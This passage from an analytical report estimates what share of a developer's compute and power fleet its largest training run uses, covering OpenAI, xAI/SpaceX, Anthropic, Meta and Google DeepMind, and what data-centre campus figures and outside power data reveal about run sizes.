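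Anthropic has not said what the chips are doing instead. Its computing bill averaged $107 million a day in the third quarter, so a run planned for a quarter of the fleet would have used about $1.1 billion of computing in six weeks. Experiments could use much of that if there are enough people to run them. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. Some of the capacity may have gone to their new work, and some to customers.

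A delay in pretraining need not reduce the power used for training, because an RL run can replace the pretraining run and become the largest run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had no inside evidence but suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the pause on their post-training anyway. Another commenter, also without inside evidence, replied that staff might expose the company if it misrepresented an ordinary gap in its schedule so publicly.

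Limits on pretraining could make that substitution more common. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wrote Anthropic's reply, which Lorica summarises as saying that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of RL and to use the wait to find better training methods. Both activities would keep chips in use.

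An outsider watching electricity meters would see little sign of chips moving from pretraining to other work. Cloud measurements by Patel and colleagues imply that if 250 MW of rated capacity moved from pretraining to serving users, its peak draw would fall by about 45 MW, which is less than 5% of a 1 GW fleet. The change would be even smaller if the chips moved to RL or large experiments.

If the fleet triples each year, a six-week delay lowers the run's planned share from 25% to 22%, unless Anthropic uses the extra chips to enlarge the run. Delaying a 100-day run from mid-November 2026 to January would also move almost half its energy use from 2026 to 2027, so that all of it falls in 2027.

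Other proposals would restrict much more than one run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, which would free most of the development chips as well. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures on their computing use and shift computing from improving AI capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They estimate the effect of a 15% cap. If the cap applied to capabilities work at every moment, no capabilities run could use more than 15% of the developer's computing, however large the fleet or its newest cluster.

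## The share worked out for named developers

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published the size of its fleet in watts over several years, so its share is the easiest to work out. Its largest known run of 2024, for GPT-4.5, probably used about a quarter of the fleet's power while it lasted and about 8% of the electricity the fleet used that year. Grok 3 used more than half of xAI's power for at least part of its run. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, outsiders lack a good figure for the run, the fleet or both, so the possible shares cover a wide range.

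### OpenAI's disclosed capacity

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. The post gives only the years, but an OpenAI chart reproduced in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) labels the same figures as year-end values.

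Friar does not say whether the figures include cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they are IT power, which excludes both. Technology companies usually quote IT power, and if the figures did include cooling and losses, OpenAI's fleet would be surprisingly small, at just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI's spending is further evidence for IT power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time, close to the 1.74 million obtained by treating the 1.9 GW as IT power.

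The early figures are coarse. The 0.2 GW for 2023 could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Friar also says that capacity grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, but that is exactly 1.9 divided by 0.2, so it probably comes from the same rounded numbers.

The public figures for 2026 are forecasts and commitments. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW by the end of the year, and another tripling would give 5.7 GW. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, though most of that capacity has yet to be built. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.6 GW was running at Abilene, Texas, the most advanced of the seven sites in OpenAI's main building programme.

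### GPT-4.5, step by step

OpenAI has never published the share of its power that a training run used. The shares below are calculated from OpenAI's capacity figures and Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4.5's run. Epoch AI has not published these shares either.

Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles), probably from May to September 2024. The chip count comes from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's estimate. The calculation uses the geometric mean of each range, which is about 63,000 chips and 122 days.

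The fleet's size during the run has to come from the year-end figures. If it grew by a constant percentage from 200 MW to 600 MW, then t years into 2024

fleet = 200 MW × 3ᵗ

The middle of the run fell in mid-July, when t was about 0.54 and the fleet's power was about 362 MW. The fleet averaged (600 − 200) ÷ ln 3, or 364 MW, over the year. Over the 8,784 hours of 2024, that comes to about 3,200 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

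| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in the run | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Power of the run, at 1,453 watts per chip | 58 MW | 92 MW | 145 MW |
| **Peak share**, of 362 MW | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 122 days | 165 days |
| Energy of the run | 126 GWh | 269 GWh | 575 GWh |
| **Annual energy share**, of 3,200 GWh | 4% | 8% | 18% |

The low and high energy shares are too extreme for a 10th-to-90th percentile range, because the low share combines the fewest chips with the shortest run and the high share combines the most chips with the longest run. If the number of chips and the length of the run vary independently, the range is about 5% to 15%.

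All the power figures are for rated power. Using actual draw instead would raise the peak share by only one or two percentage points, because inference made up less than a third of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Other assumptions about the fleet matter more. The next table changes them one at a time and keeps the run at 92 MW.

| Changed assumption | Fleet in mid-July 2024 | Peak share |
|---|---|---|
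| The fleet grew by the same number of megawatts each month | 416 MW | 22% |
| The true year-end figures were 0.25 and 0.65 GW | 419 MW | 22% |
| The true year-end figures were 0.15 and 0.55 GW | 303 MW | 30% |
| OpenAI's figures include cooling, at a PUE of 1.37 | 265 MW | 35% |
| The fleet was a third larger, as spending suggests | 477 MW | 19% |
| Microsoft's chips for OpenAI's models count, at the high-end figure | 452 MW | 20% |

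The "third larger" row uses Epoch AI's second estimate, which is based on OpenAI's cloud spending. It puts OpenAI's fleet at 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from the power figures. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because estimating the fleet's size on a single date from a year's spending takes more guesswork.

The number of chips affects the share more than any of these changes, and the top of Epoch AI's range for that number may be too low. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists GPT-4.5 among the models trained across multiple clusters. If Goodyear was only one of the clusters used for GPT-4.5, the run could have used more chips than the site held.

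If development took 71% of OpenAI's power in 2024, as it did of its spending, about 257 MW was available for everything other than serving users. Training GPT-4.5 would have used 36% of that for four months, compared with a quarter of the whole fleet's power.

The cost calculation gives a lower figure than the energy calculation. The middle values imply about 185 million chip-hours. At $2.12 an hour, the middle of Epoch AI's $1.50–3.00 range, the run cost about $390 million. That is 5.6% of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing that year.

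The shares of 5.6% and 8% differ because the fleet's power and its bill don't quite match. A fleet averaging 364 MW has about 250,000 H100s, which would have cost $4.7 billion for the year at $2.12 an hour. OpenAI's bill was one and a half times that. If OpenAI paid more than $2.12 an hour for all its chips, GPT-4.5 also cost more, and its share of the bill was about 8%. If the fleet was instead larger than 250,000 H100s, GPT-4.5's share of the energy was closer to 6%.

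### OpenAI after GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5's training run used 92 MW, which is about 5% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That percentage is a fair measure of how much room the company had gained for larger runs, but not of the share of its power that the run used at the time.

GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, and OpenAI's fleet was larger by then. The fleet probably passed 0.85 GW in April 2025, four months before GPT-5's release. A 92 MW run would then have used 11% of its power. GPT-5's run could have drawn more than 92 MW, despite using less computing, if it used more chips for a shorter time. OpenAI may also have carried out a larger run in 2025 for a model it did not release.

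OpenAI's fleet was about 3.2 GW in mid-2026, if the outside forecasts for the end of the year are right. The earlier guess of 250–500 MW for the largest run of 2026 would be 8–15% of that, if the run was OpenAI's. A run would have needed about 800 MW to use a quarter of the fleet's power again, which is more than the whole Abilene site could supply in April. OpenAI would have had to spread the run over several sites or wait for a larger site.

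### xAI's concentrated fleet

xAI began training Grok 3 with nearly all its chips in one new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus were running in September 2024, and that xAI had another 20,000 to 60,000 H100e elsewhere, most of it probably rented. The company had used 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle to train Grok 2. A second group of 100,000 chips at Colossus came online in stages until about February 2025.

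Almost all these chips belonged to Nvidia's H100 generation and used about the same power, so a run's share of the chips is roughly its share of the power. Each share in the table is the run size given earlier divided by Epoch AI's estimate of the developer's fleet. For Grok 3, the lower figure assumes that the run filled only three of the site's four halls.

| Date | Run | Power of the run | Fleet | Peak share |
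|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Grok 3 | 109–145 MW | 195 MW | 56–75% |
| End of 2024 | Grok 3 | 109–145 MW | 295 MW | 37–49% |
| Spring 2025 | Grok 4 | 145–290 MW | 355–420 MW | 35–82% |
| April 2026 | Grok 5, if it filled one cluster | 240–250 MW | 930 MW | 26–27% |

The September row assumes training began as soon as the site opened. If it began two months later, the run started at a lower share because more of the second group was already working.

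xAI could give one run so much of its fleet partly because it had few users to serve. Epoch AI thinks the company spent less on inference than on research and development in 2024. The new site also suited a large run, as new clusters usually do. Other developers had neither advantage to the same degree.

The fleet then grew much faster than the runs. By April 2026 it included Colossus 1, two clusters at Colossus 2 and some rented chips. SpaceX gives a round figure of 1.0 GW for its two Memphis sites at the end of March, close to the 930 MW in the table. Grok 5's upper limit of 490 MW would have been 53% of the 930 MW, and an equal seventh of Colossus 2 would have been 8%.

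Renting chips to other companies raises the share because it shrinks the developer's own fleet. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May, SpaceXAI lost about 350 MW, so a 250 MW run went from 27% of its fleet to 43%. The third cluster at Colossus 2 lowered the share to about 24% by mid-June, though that figure still counts the part of the site that SpaceX was also renting out.

### Anthropic

The usual figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, is an estimate by OpenAI, its main rival. OpenAI sent it to investors in an April 2026 memo, according to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Quartz (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to go public at the time and describes the memo as an argument that OpenAI had a structural lead, which a low figure for Anthropic would support.

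Even so, the number is plausible. Amazon's Indiana campus alone accounts for about 600 MW of it. According to Epoch AI, a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had around 200,000 H100e, or about 265 MW if it held Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic was probably its only user. Together, the two sites come to nearly 0.9 GW, before counting the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rented in large numbers. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

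Anthropic has not disclosed the size of any training run, but several facts limit the share one could have taken:

- **Customers.** Serving took about 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. A run could not have used more than about 73% of the fleet unless the company took chips away from customers.
- **Chip type.** Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips made up 52% of the fleet's power at the end of 2025, with a range of 35–70%. A pretraining run on Trainium2 alone could not have exceeded that.
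- **Site.** A run confined to the Indiana campus could have taken at most about 44% of 1.4 GW. If the true fleet was 1.0 GW the limit rises to 61%, and if it was 1.9 GW it falls to 32%.

The last two limits disappear if Anthropic trained across different chips or several sites, which RL makes easier.

Anthropic's budget gives a rough idea of how far below those limits a run might fall. Epoch AI estimates that development took about 60% of the company's computing spending in 2025. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 10–23% of development spending. If the same was true at Anthropic, all its final runs together used 6–14% of the year's computing. If a single 100-day run used that whole amount and the fleet stayed the same size, its peak share would be 22–50%. Several smaller runs would each have taken less. This estimate relies on figures from three other companies, and Anthropic may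 divide its budget quite differently.

The size of recent frontier runs gives a low estimate. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 35 to 94 million H100-hours and draw 21–57 MW over 100 days, or 1.5–4% of 1.4 GW. Anthropic's largest run may have been several times bigger, as Grok 4's was, so the public record neither confirms nor rules out even a few percent.

Spending gives the newest indication of the size of Anthropic's fleet. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and ended it with perhaps 1.4 GW. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.9 billion, which implies a fleet of about 4.6 GW if a dollar still bought as much power.

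That estimate is probably too high, because rental prices for AI chips have risen and Anthropic paid extra for short-term contracts. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year, which alone would reduce the estimate to 3.5 GW. In its memo, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW by the end of 2026, while the outside forecasts give 5–6 GW. A training run of 250–500 MW would use 5–14% of the power of a 3.5–4.6 GW fleet.

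Announced deals cannot replace these estimates. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans for 1.43 GW of IT capacity at five data centres for Anthropic, and for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. Lenders raised the money for the buildings before construction began, and release the money for the chips in about 16 stages over more than a year. The buildings are meant to house the chips, so adding the two figures would count much of the capacity twice.

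### Meta and Google DeepMind

Most of the uncertainty for Meta and Google is about the size of the fleet, because neither company says how many of its chips go to its AI laboratory. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, with 90% ranges for 2025. Epoch AI has no power figures for DeepMind or Meta, so the last column shows its chip estimates converted to power at 977 H100e per megawatt for DeepMind and 945 for Meta. The SpaceXAI figure is the sum of the chips at each site.

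| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | IT power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 1.6 GW |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.1 GW |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 0.7 GW |

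For DeepMind and Meta the top of the range is more than two and a half times the bottom. For SpaceXAI, whose chips sit mostly in two well-documented buildings, it is only a third higher. (The post in which Epoch AI launched these estimates has a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000.)

Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model it never released, on 32,000 H100s, which would need about 46 MW. That is 13% of the estimated power of the laboratory's fleet at the end of 2024, with a range of 7% to 26% because the fleet's size is uncertain. It is about 6% of the power of all the AI chips Meta had in operation. Meta had also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, and Behemoth used the equivalent of a third of it, so a developer's largest run can be much smaller than its largest cluster.

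Meta's statements about its spending don't settle the size of the laboratory's fleet. Early in 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI. The laboratory could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because the total includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, if 70% of the budget went to AI and the core business took 51% of the total, the core business could have absorbed the 30% unrelated to AI plus only 21% for AI chips and buildings. That would leave the laboratory 49% of the budget, or 70% of the AI spending. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80% for the laboratory's share of Meta's working chips in 2025.

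Epoch AI has to estimate Google DeepMind's fleet in several steps. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 69%, or 3.4 million, was installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its computing for machine learning serves the cloud business. That half includes businesses' paid use of Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of what was running, or about 1.58 million H100e.

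The two guesses matter most, and the evidence for them conflicts. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of all Google's computing. If that is right, and both this training and consumer Gemini run on the half of Google's computing not used for its cloud business, little or nothing in that half is left for search, advertising and maps. Google's accounts suggest a large research fleet but don't show its exact size. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, recorded $16.8 billion under a heading that is mainly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind pays much less per unit of computing, so it may well have had more chips for research than OpenAI did.

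Google has not disclosed the size of a recent run either. A hypothetical 250 MW run would use 15% of the estimated power of DeepMind's fleet at the end of 2025, or 10% to 24% across Epoch AI's range. Because the fleet estimate is so uncertain, even knowing a Gemini model's chip count would leave its share uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

### The industry-wide ratio

People sometimes use a different ratio in place of these shares. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that all AI training will use about five times as much computing as the largest single run. The report gives no year for that figure, which it uses to check whether its forecasts for 2030 are realistic. The largest run would then use a fifth of all AI training computing, which is only coincidentally close to the quarter of OpenAI's power that GPT-4.5's training run used.

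The five-to-one ratio depends on how many companies train models of nearly the largest size. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 11 models in 2030 that each use more than a tenth as much computing as the largest run. If the other ten were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the largest run and its full size, they would average 39% of it. All 11 together would then use 4.9 times as much computing as the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 14 to 16 models a year in that range from 2025 to 2028, and the same calculation gives a ratio of six or seven. With only three such models, as in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the ratio falls to 1.8.

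So the ratio can change a lot while every developer uses its own fleet in the same way. It rises when a new competitor trains a large model, even though no existing run uses a smaller share of its developer's power than before.

The ratio also covers only the training of notable models. It excludes inference, experiments and models that developers never announce, which together use most of a fleet. The choice of total therefore makes a large difference. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 1.3 times as much on all its final training runs as on GPT-4.5's alone, and about 18 times as much on computing overall.

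Epoch AI's middle projection implies that the training runs of all notable models would need about 1 GW in 2026, averaged over the year. The five developers' fleets had about 6.7 GW at the end of 2025. If the five-to-one ratio held in 2026, the largest run would average 0.2 GW over the year. That is 20% of the power for training notable models and 3% of the five fleets' power at the start of the year.

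## What a campus's reported size says about a training run

The reported size of a campus, a group of data-centre buildings on one site, can set an upper limit on the power of a training run held within it, but it does not give the run's actual power. News reports usually give a campus's size as a single number in gigawatts, which often includes unfinished buildings, power for cooling, and chips that other companies rent. The power left for the largest run may be only a tenth of the reported figure.

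### Why a campus and a run differ in size

EPRI points out that a training run may occupy only part of a data centre or extend over several, as Google's Gemini runs did. Companies may also build more than they end up needing. A big campus gives a developer the option of a very large run, but if that run turns out not to be worthwhile, the chips can train smaller models or serve users instead.

A campus also outlasts the runs on it. Many frontier runs take about 100 days, but a large campus takes years to build, and its chips cost too much to leave idle between runs, so the site keeps drawing power after a run ends. A building's purpose can also change. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) notes that Meta's Prometheus site began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and that its plan changed only in early 2025.

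### Questions to ask of a headline figure

A reader can roughly estimate a training run's power use from a campus's reported size by answering five questions. They work best in the order below, because outsiders can usually answer the early ones but often have to guess at the later ones.

The first thing to check about a campus's reported size is whether the power is announced or operating. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that companies have announced since early 2021. Some projects never get past a request for electricity, and GlobeSt mentions "phantom data centers" whose backers have no firm plans to build. Serious plans also change. In 2025 EPRI listed a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin for OpenAI at 1.5 GW by 2027, but noted that Microsoft might have cancelled or delayed it. Epoch AI's *Largest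 AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 2,263 MW in 2028 for what appears to be the same campus.

Operating figures need a date as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its estimates, shows the figure for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, rising from 421 MW to 618 MW on 28 October 2026 and to 824 MW on 1 November. The first increase was a correction and the second was new capacity. By 1 November, a week-old figure was about half the current one.

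A campus's reported size may be its facility power or only its IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. Abilene is usually reported as 1.2 GW, but Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus will have 824 MW of IT power. Both can be right, because 824 MW at a peak PUE (facility power divided by IT power) of 1.4 is 1.15 GW. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a total of 20.4 GW of facility capacity and 15.7 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.3.

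The third question is whether the site has one tenant or several. The campus owner, the chip owner and the developer using the chips may be three different companies, and headlines often name only one. A developer's training run can use only the chips the developer controls.

Even a sole tenant may use the chips for something other than training, such as serving users. Developers rarely publish the split between training and other uses for a single site, and the company-wide split is a poor substitute because a developer may train on its newest campus and serve users from older ones.

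A campus's chips may form one networked cluster or many. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. The network matters most for pretraining, which needs fast links between all its chips, so four separate 250 MW clusters cannot easily host a 1 GW run, even on the same campus.

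### An invented campus

Suppose a company announces a 2 GW campus, and a frontier developer is its main tenant.

| Question | Answer | Power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| How much has the company announced? | 2 GW | 2,000 MW |
| How much operates? | 600 MW of facility power | 600 MW |
| How much of that is IT power? | All but the overhead, at a PUE of 1.2 | 500 MW |
| How much does the developer use? | 80% | 400 MW |
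| How much of that goes to its largest run? | Half | 200 MW |
| Does one network join those chips? | Yes | 200 MW |

The run draws 200 MW, a tenth of the campus's reported size. Outsiders can determine the first two reductions from satellite images and permits, and these together cut the figure by a factor of four. The next two cut it by another factor of 2.5 and depend on information that is usually private. An outsider who knew only that the developer used 60–100% of the site and devoted 25–75% of its chips there to the run would estimate the run's power at 75 to 375 MW.

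The network can further limit how much power a single run uses. If the developer's 400 MW were split equally among four separate clusters, a pretraining run confined to one of them could draw no more than 100 MW.

These campus figures don't give the run's share of the developer's total power, because the developer probably has chips elsewhere. At its peak, the run uses 200 MW, half of the developer's 400 MW on this campus. If the developer had another 600 MW at other sites, its total would be 1,000 MW and the run's peak share would be 20%.

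### Colossus 1 and 2

Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world to exceed the 1 GW threshold for AI computing* reports that Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had started up as the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power in January and 490 MW in April. Cooling doesn't explain the gap, since including it would bring the April figure to less than 700 MW. Komersant's article also mentions seven gas turbines of 35 MW each at the site, and their total of 245 MW is close to Epoch AI's January estimate. Musk may have been describing the full plan, since Epoch AI expects the site to reach about 1.5 GW of IT power in early 2027.

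By September 2026 Colossus 2 had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, but SpaceX was not keeping all of it for Grok 5. Its May filing, quoted by Willison, describes agreements that give Anthropic capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. 新智元 puts the deal at about 325,000 chips. Colossus 1 holds 220,000 to 230,000 of them, which leaves about 100,000 at Colossus 2.

Epoch AI reports that Google also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October for $920 million a month, and that Reflection, a smaller AI developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month. At Google's price per chip, Reflection's payment would cover about 18,000 chips. Both companies' chips are probably at Colossus 2, because Anthropic has taken all of Colossus 1. The table divides the site's power in proportion to the number of chips.

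| Colossus 2, October 2026 | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 100,000 | 215 MW |
| Google | 110,000 | 237 MW |
| Reflection | about 18,000 | 39 MW |
| Left for SpaceX | about 212,000 | 456 MW |
| Whole site | about 440,000 | 946 MW |

On these assumptions, SpaceX had a little under half of the site's power for itself. That share had to cover Grok 5, the other models in training, experiments, and the work of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX bought in 2026. If Grok 5 took half of SpaceX's share, it would have drawn 228 MW, less than a quarter of the gigawatt that Musk announced in January.

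The limit changes quickly. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 MW, to 1,246 MW. If SpaceX kept all of the increase, its own share grew to about 756 MW. That share can also change without any construction, because either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice.

Tenants also affect the share of the fleet's power that a run uses. A 250 MW run would use about 24% of SpaceXAI's power if the chips rented to tenants are counted, and about 46% if they are excluded. Adding the extra 300 MW to the total without rented chips would lower the share from 46% to about 30%.

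In its filing, SpaceX reported roughly 1 GW for the two Colossus sites combined, but the sites were not a single cluster. Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the two campuses SpaceX tried to connect it to, and Constantin lists an ageing network among the obstacles to connecting them. The combined figure is therefore a poor guide to the largest pretraining run SpaceX could have carried out.

SpaceX's AI laboratory built Colossus 1 for training runs that have since ended. The campus still draws power under the same name, but its size has not limited any Grok run since Anthropic took it over.

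### Project Rainier

Amazon built Project Rainier for Anthropic, and its largest campus is at New Carlisle, Indiana. OODA Loop's *At Amazon's Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I.* describes the planned 2.2 GW complex as "one giant machine", with fibre connecting every chip. According to *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company might use all of the campus's processing power to build a single system.

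This is the closest any public plan comes to matching one training run with one campus, but it was only an option. EPRI notes that Amazon may use the campus for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary, or once the chips become dated.

The reported 2.2 GW is the planned power of the finished campus, and it probably includes cooling. If it does, a peak PUE of 1.2 would leave 1.83 GW for IT equipment, close to the 1.925 GW that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects for early 2028. In October 2026, 18 of the 32 planned buildings were operating and the campus had 1.037 GW of IT power, less than half of the reported 2.2 GW.

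Anthropic appears to be the only tenant, so the third question removes nothing. The fourth probably removes a good deal, because Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) says that the chips are for both training and running Claude. Serving users accounted for 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. If it took the same share of the campus's power, 757 MW would remain for all development. The true figure could be well above or below 757 MW, because nobody outside Anthropic and AWS knows where Anthropic serves most of its users.

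The network's reach is also uncertain. Each of the first 16 buildings has about 57 MW of IT power, so a pretraining run confined to one building would use only a small fraction of the campus's power. Fibre connecting every chip would remove that limit, but neither company has published the size of the largest run trained over the network.

The mix of chips may prevent a run on the full 1,925 MW even if the network allows it. Epoch AI assumes the last 14 buildings will hold Trainium3 chips, while the first 18 have Trainium2. The finished campus would then have 1,037 MW of the older chips and 888 MW of the newer ones, which do more computing per watt. Anthropic could avoid the problems of mixed hardware by pretraining on the newer chips and using the older ones for RL attempts or serving users. In that case, the site would never host the campus-wide pretraining run that the early reports described.

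Project Rainier is also larger than the Indiana campus, so figures for the whole project can mislead anyone estimating the size of a training run. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in late October that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips and that the project extended over three states. Earlier that month, the head of Amazon's cloud business had said that Indiana had about 500,000, so roughly half of the project's chips were elsewhere. One of the other sites is probably in Canton, Mississippi, where Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* estimates 284 MW of IT power but marks Anthropic's use as speculative. If Anthropic could train across both campuses, the limit would rise from 1,037 to 1,321 MW.

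### From a forecast run to a fleet

The power of a future run can also be used to estimate the fleet its developer would need. EPRI forecasts that the largest runs will draw more than 4 GW by 2030, including cooling. Dividing that figure by the run's peak share of its developer's power gives the power of the whole fleet.

If a training run uses 25% of the developer's fleet, about GPT-4.5's share, a 4 GW run implies a fleet of 16 GW. If it uses 10%, the fleet is 40 GW. The fleet would be smallest if the run used every chip that wasn't serving users, leaving no power for experiments. In that case, the developer would need at least 5.5 GW if serving took 27% of the fleet, as at Anthropic, and at least 8 GW if it took half, as at OpenAI in 2025.

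A fleet of 16 GW is large but within the range of current plans. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and uses 12 GW as an example. EPRI's 4 GW would be roughly 3 GW of IT power, a quarter of the 12 GW.

EPRI also cites a faster prediction from Anthropic, that frontier training would need a networked cluster of 5 GW by 2027, though Anthropic gave no concrete plan for building one. This prediction fails the same test by a wider margin. If the run used a quarter of Anthropic's fleet, the whole fleet would be 20 GW. Outside forecasts put the fleet at 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, so it would have to more than triple in a year, or the run would have to use an unusually large share of it.

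EPRI argues that multi-gigawatt training runs would require at least tens of gigawatts across the industry, because the largest clusters hold only 100,000 to 200,000 of the millions of AI chips in use. This minimum is sound, since several developers would be training at once and all of them would also be serving users. But the total can't be calculated from the share of capacity that the largest run uses today, because EPRI projects that the largest runs will grow faster than the industry. EPRI puts the largest runs of 2025 at 100–150 MW and the world's AI capacity at about 10 GW, so one run used 1–1.5% of it. At that percentage, a 4 GW run in 2030 would imply 270–400 GW worldwide, but EPRI projects only 60–140 GW for that year.

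A 4 GW run would use about 3 GW of IT power, more than any campus in Epoch AI's ranking will have when finished, including the Wisconsin site at 2,263 MW. Unless someone builds a larger campus, the developer would have to split the run across several.

### What power data reveals from outside

A training run confined to one site cannot draw more power than the site can supply, so outsiders can use the site's capacity at the time of the run as a firm upper limit. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power for the three main sites discussed here.

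| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 139 MW | – | – |
| June 2025 | 278 MW | – | 398 MW |
| January 2026 | 340 MW | 239 MW | 626 MW |
| April 2026 | 340 MW | 490 MW | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | 340 MW | 946 MW | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 340 MW | 946 MW | 1,037 MW |

Limits like these can rule out some claims. For example, nobody could have carried out a 500 MW training run at Colossus 2 alone in January 2026, whatever its owner had announced.

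The limits are estimates. Epoch AI expects its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means between about 740 and 1,450 MW. Multiplying a known number of chips by the power each uses gives a more reliable figure than estimating it from cooling equipment. The dates are also uncertain because Epoch AI often assumes that an Amazon building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, so the real limit may have risen months earlier or later than the table shows.

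Utility records can miss power that a site generates itself. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, puts the grid supply at Colossus 1 at 300 MW, and Colossus 2 depends heavily on its own gas turbines, so a limit based only on the local utility's figures would be too low. Counting turbines can make it too high, because Cleanview's list for the Colossus sites includes 1,900 MW still on order.

Even perfect records of a site's power draw would not show whether a large run was under way. Suppose a site with 500 MW of IT capacity draws a steady 375 MW, which is within the 60–80% of capacity that sites typically average. One large run could account for that draw, but so could ten small ones or a mixture of RL, experiments and serving.

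Changes in a campus's power use over a day help a little in distinguishing training from serving users. Power for serving users tends to fall at night, while a pretraining run continues. But a developer can fill the quiet hours with other work, as DeepSeek does, which keeps the total level. On-site batteries, such as those at Colossus 2, can also smooth out changes before they reach the grid.

A change in power can have causes unrelated to training. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site's capacity fell from 340 to 268 MW in September 2025, while the owner was replacing cooling equipment, and returned to 340 MW in November. Without satellite images, an observer might have mistaken the drop for the end of a training run and the recovery for the start of another.

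Growth in a campus's power doesn't mean that a model is making progress. Colossus 2's capacity roughly quadrupled between January and June 2026, but xAI did not release Grok 5 in the first quarter as planned. 新智元 reports that Musk later said his team had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training, reinforcement learning and inference. Grok 3 came out about five months after Colossus 1 opened, but Grok 5 was still unreleased more than 13 months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 opened.

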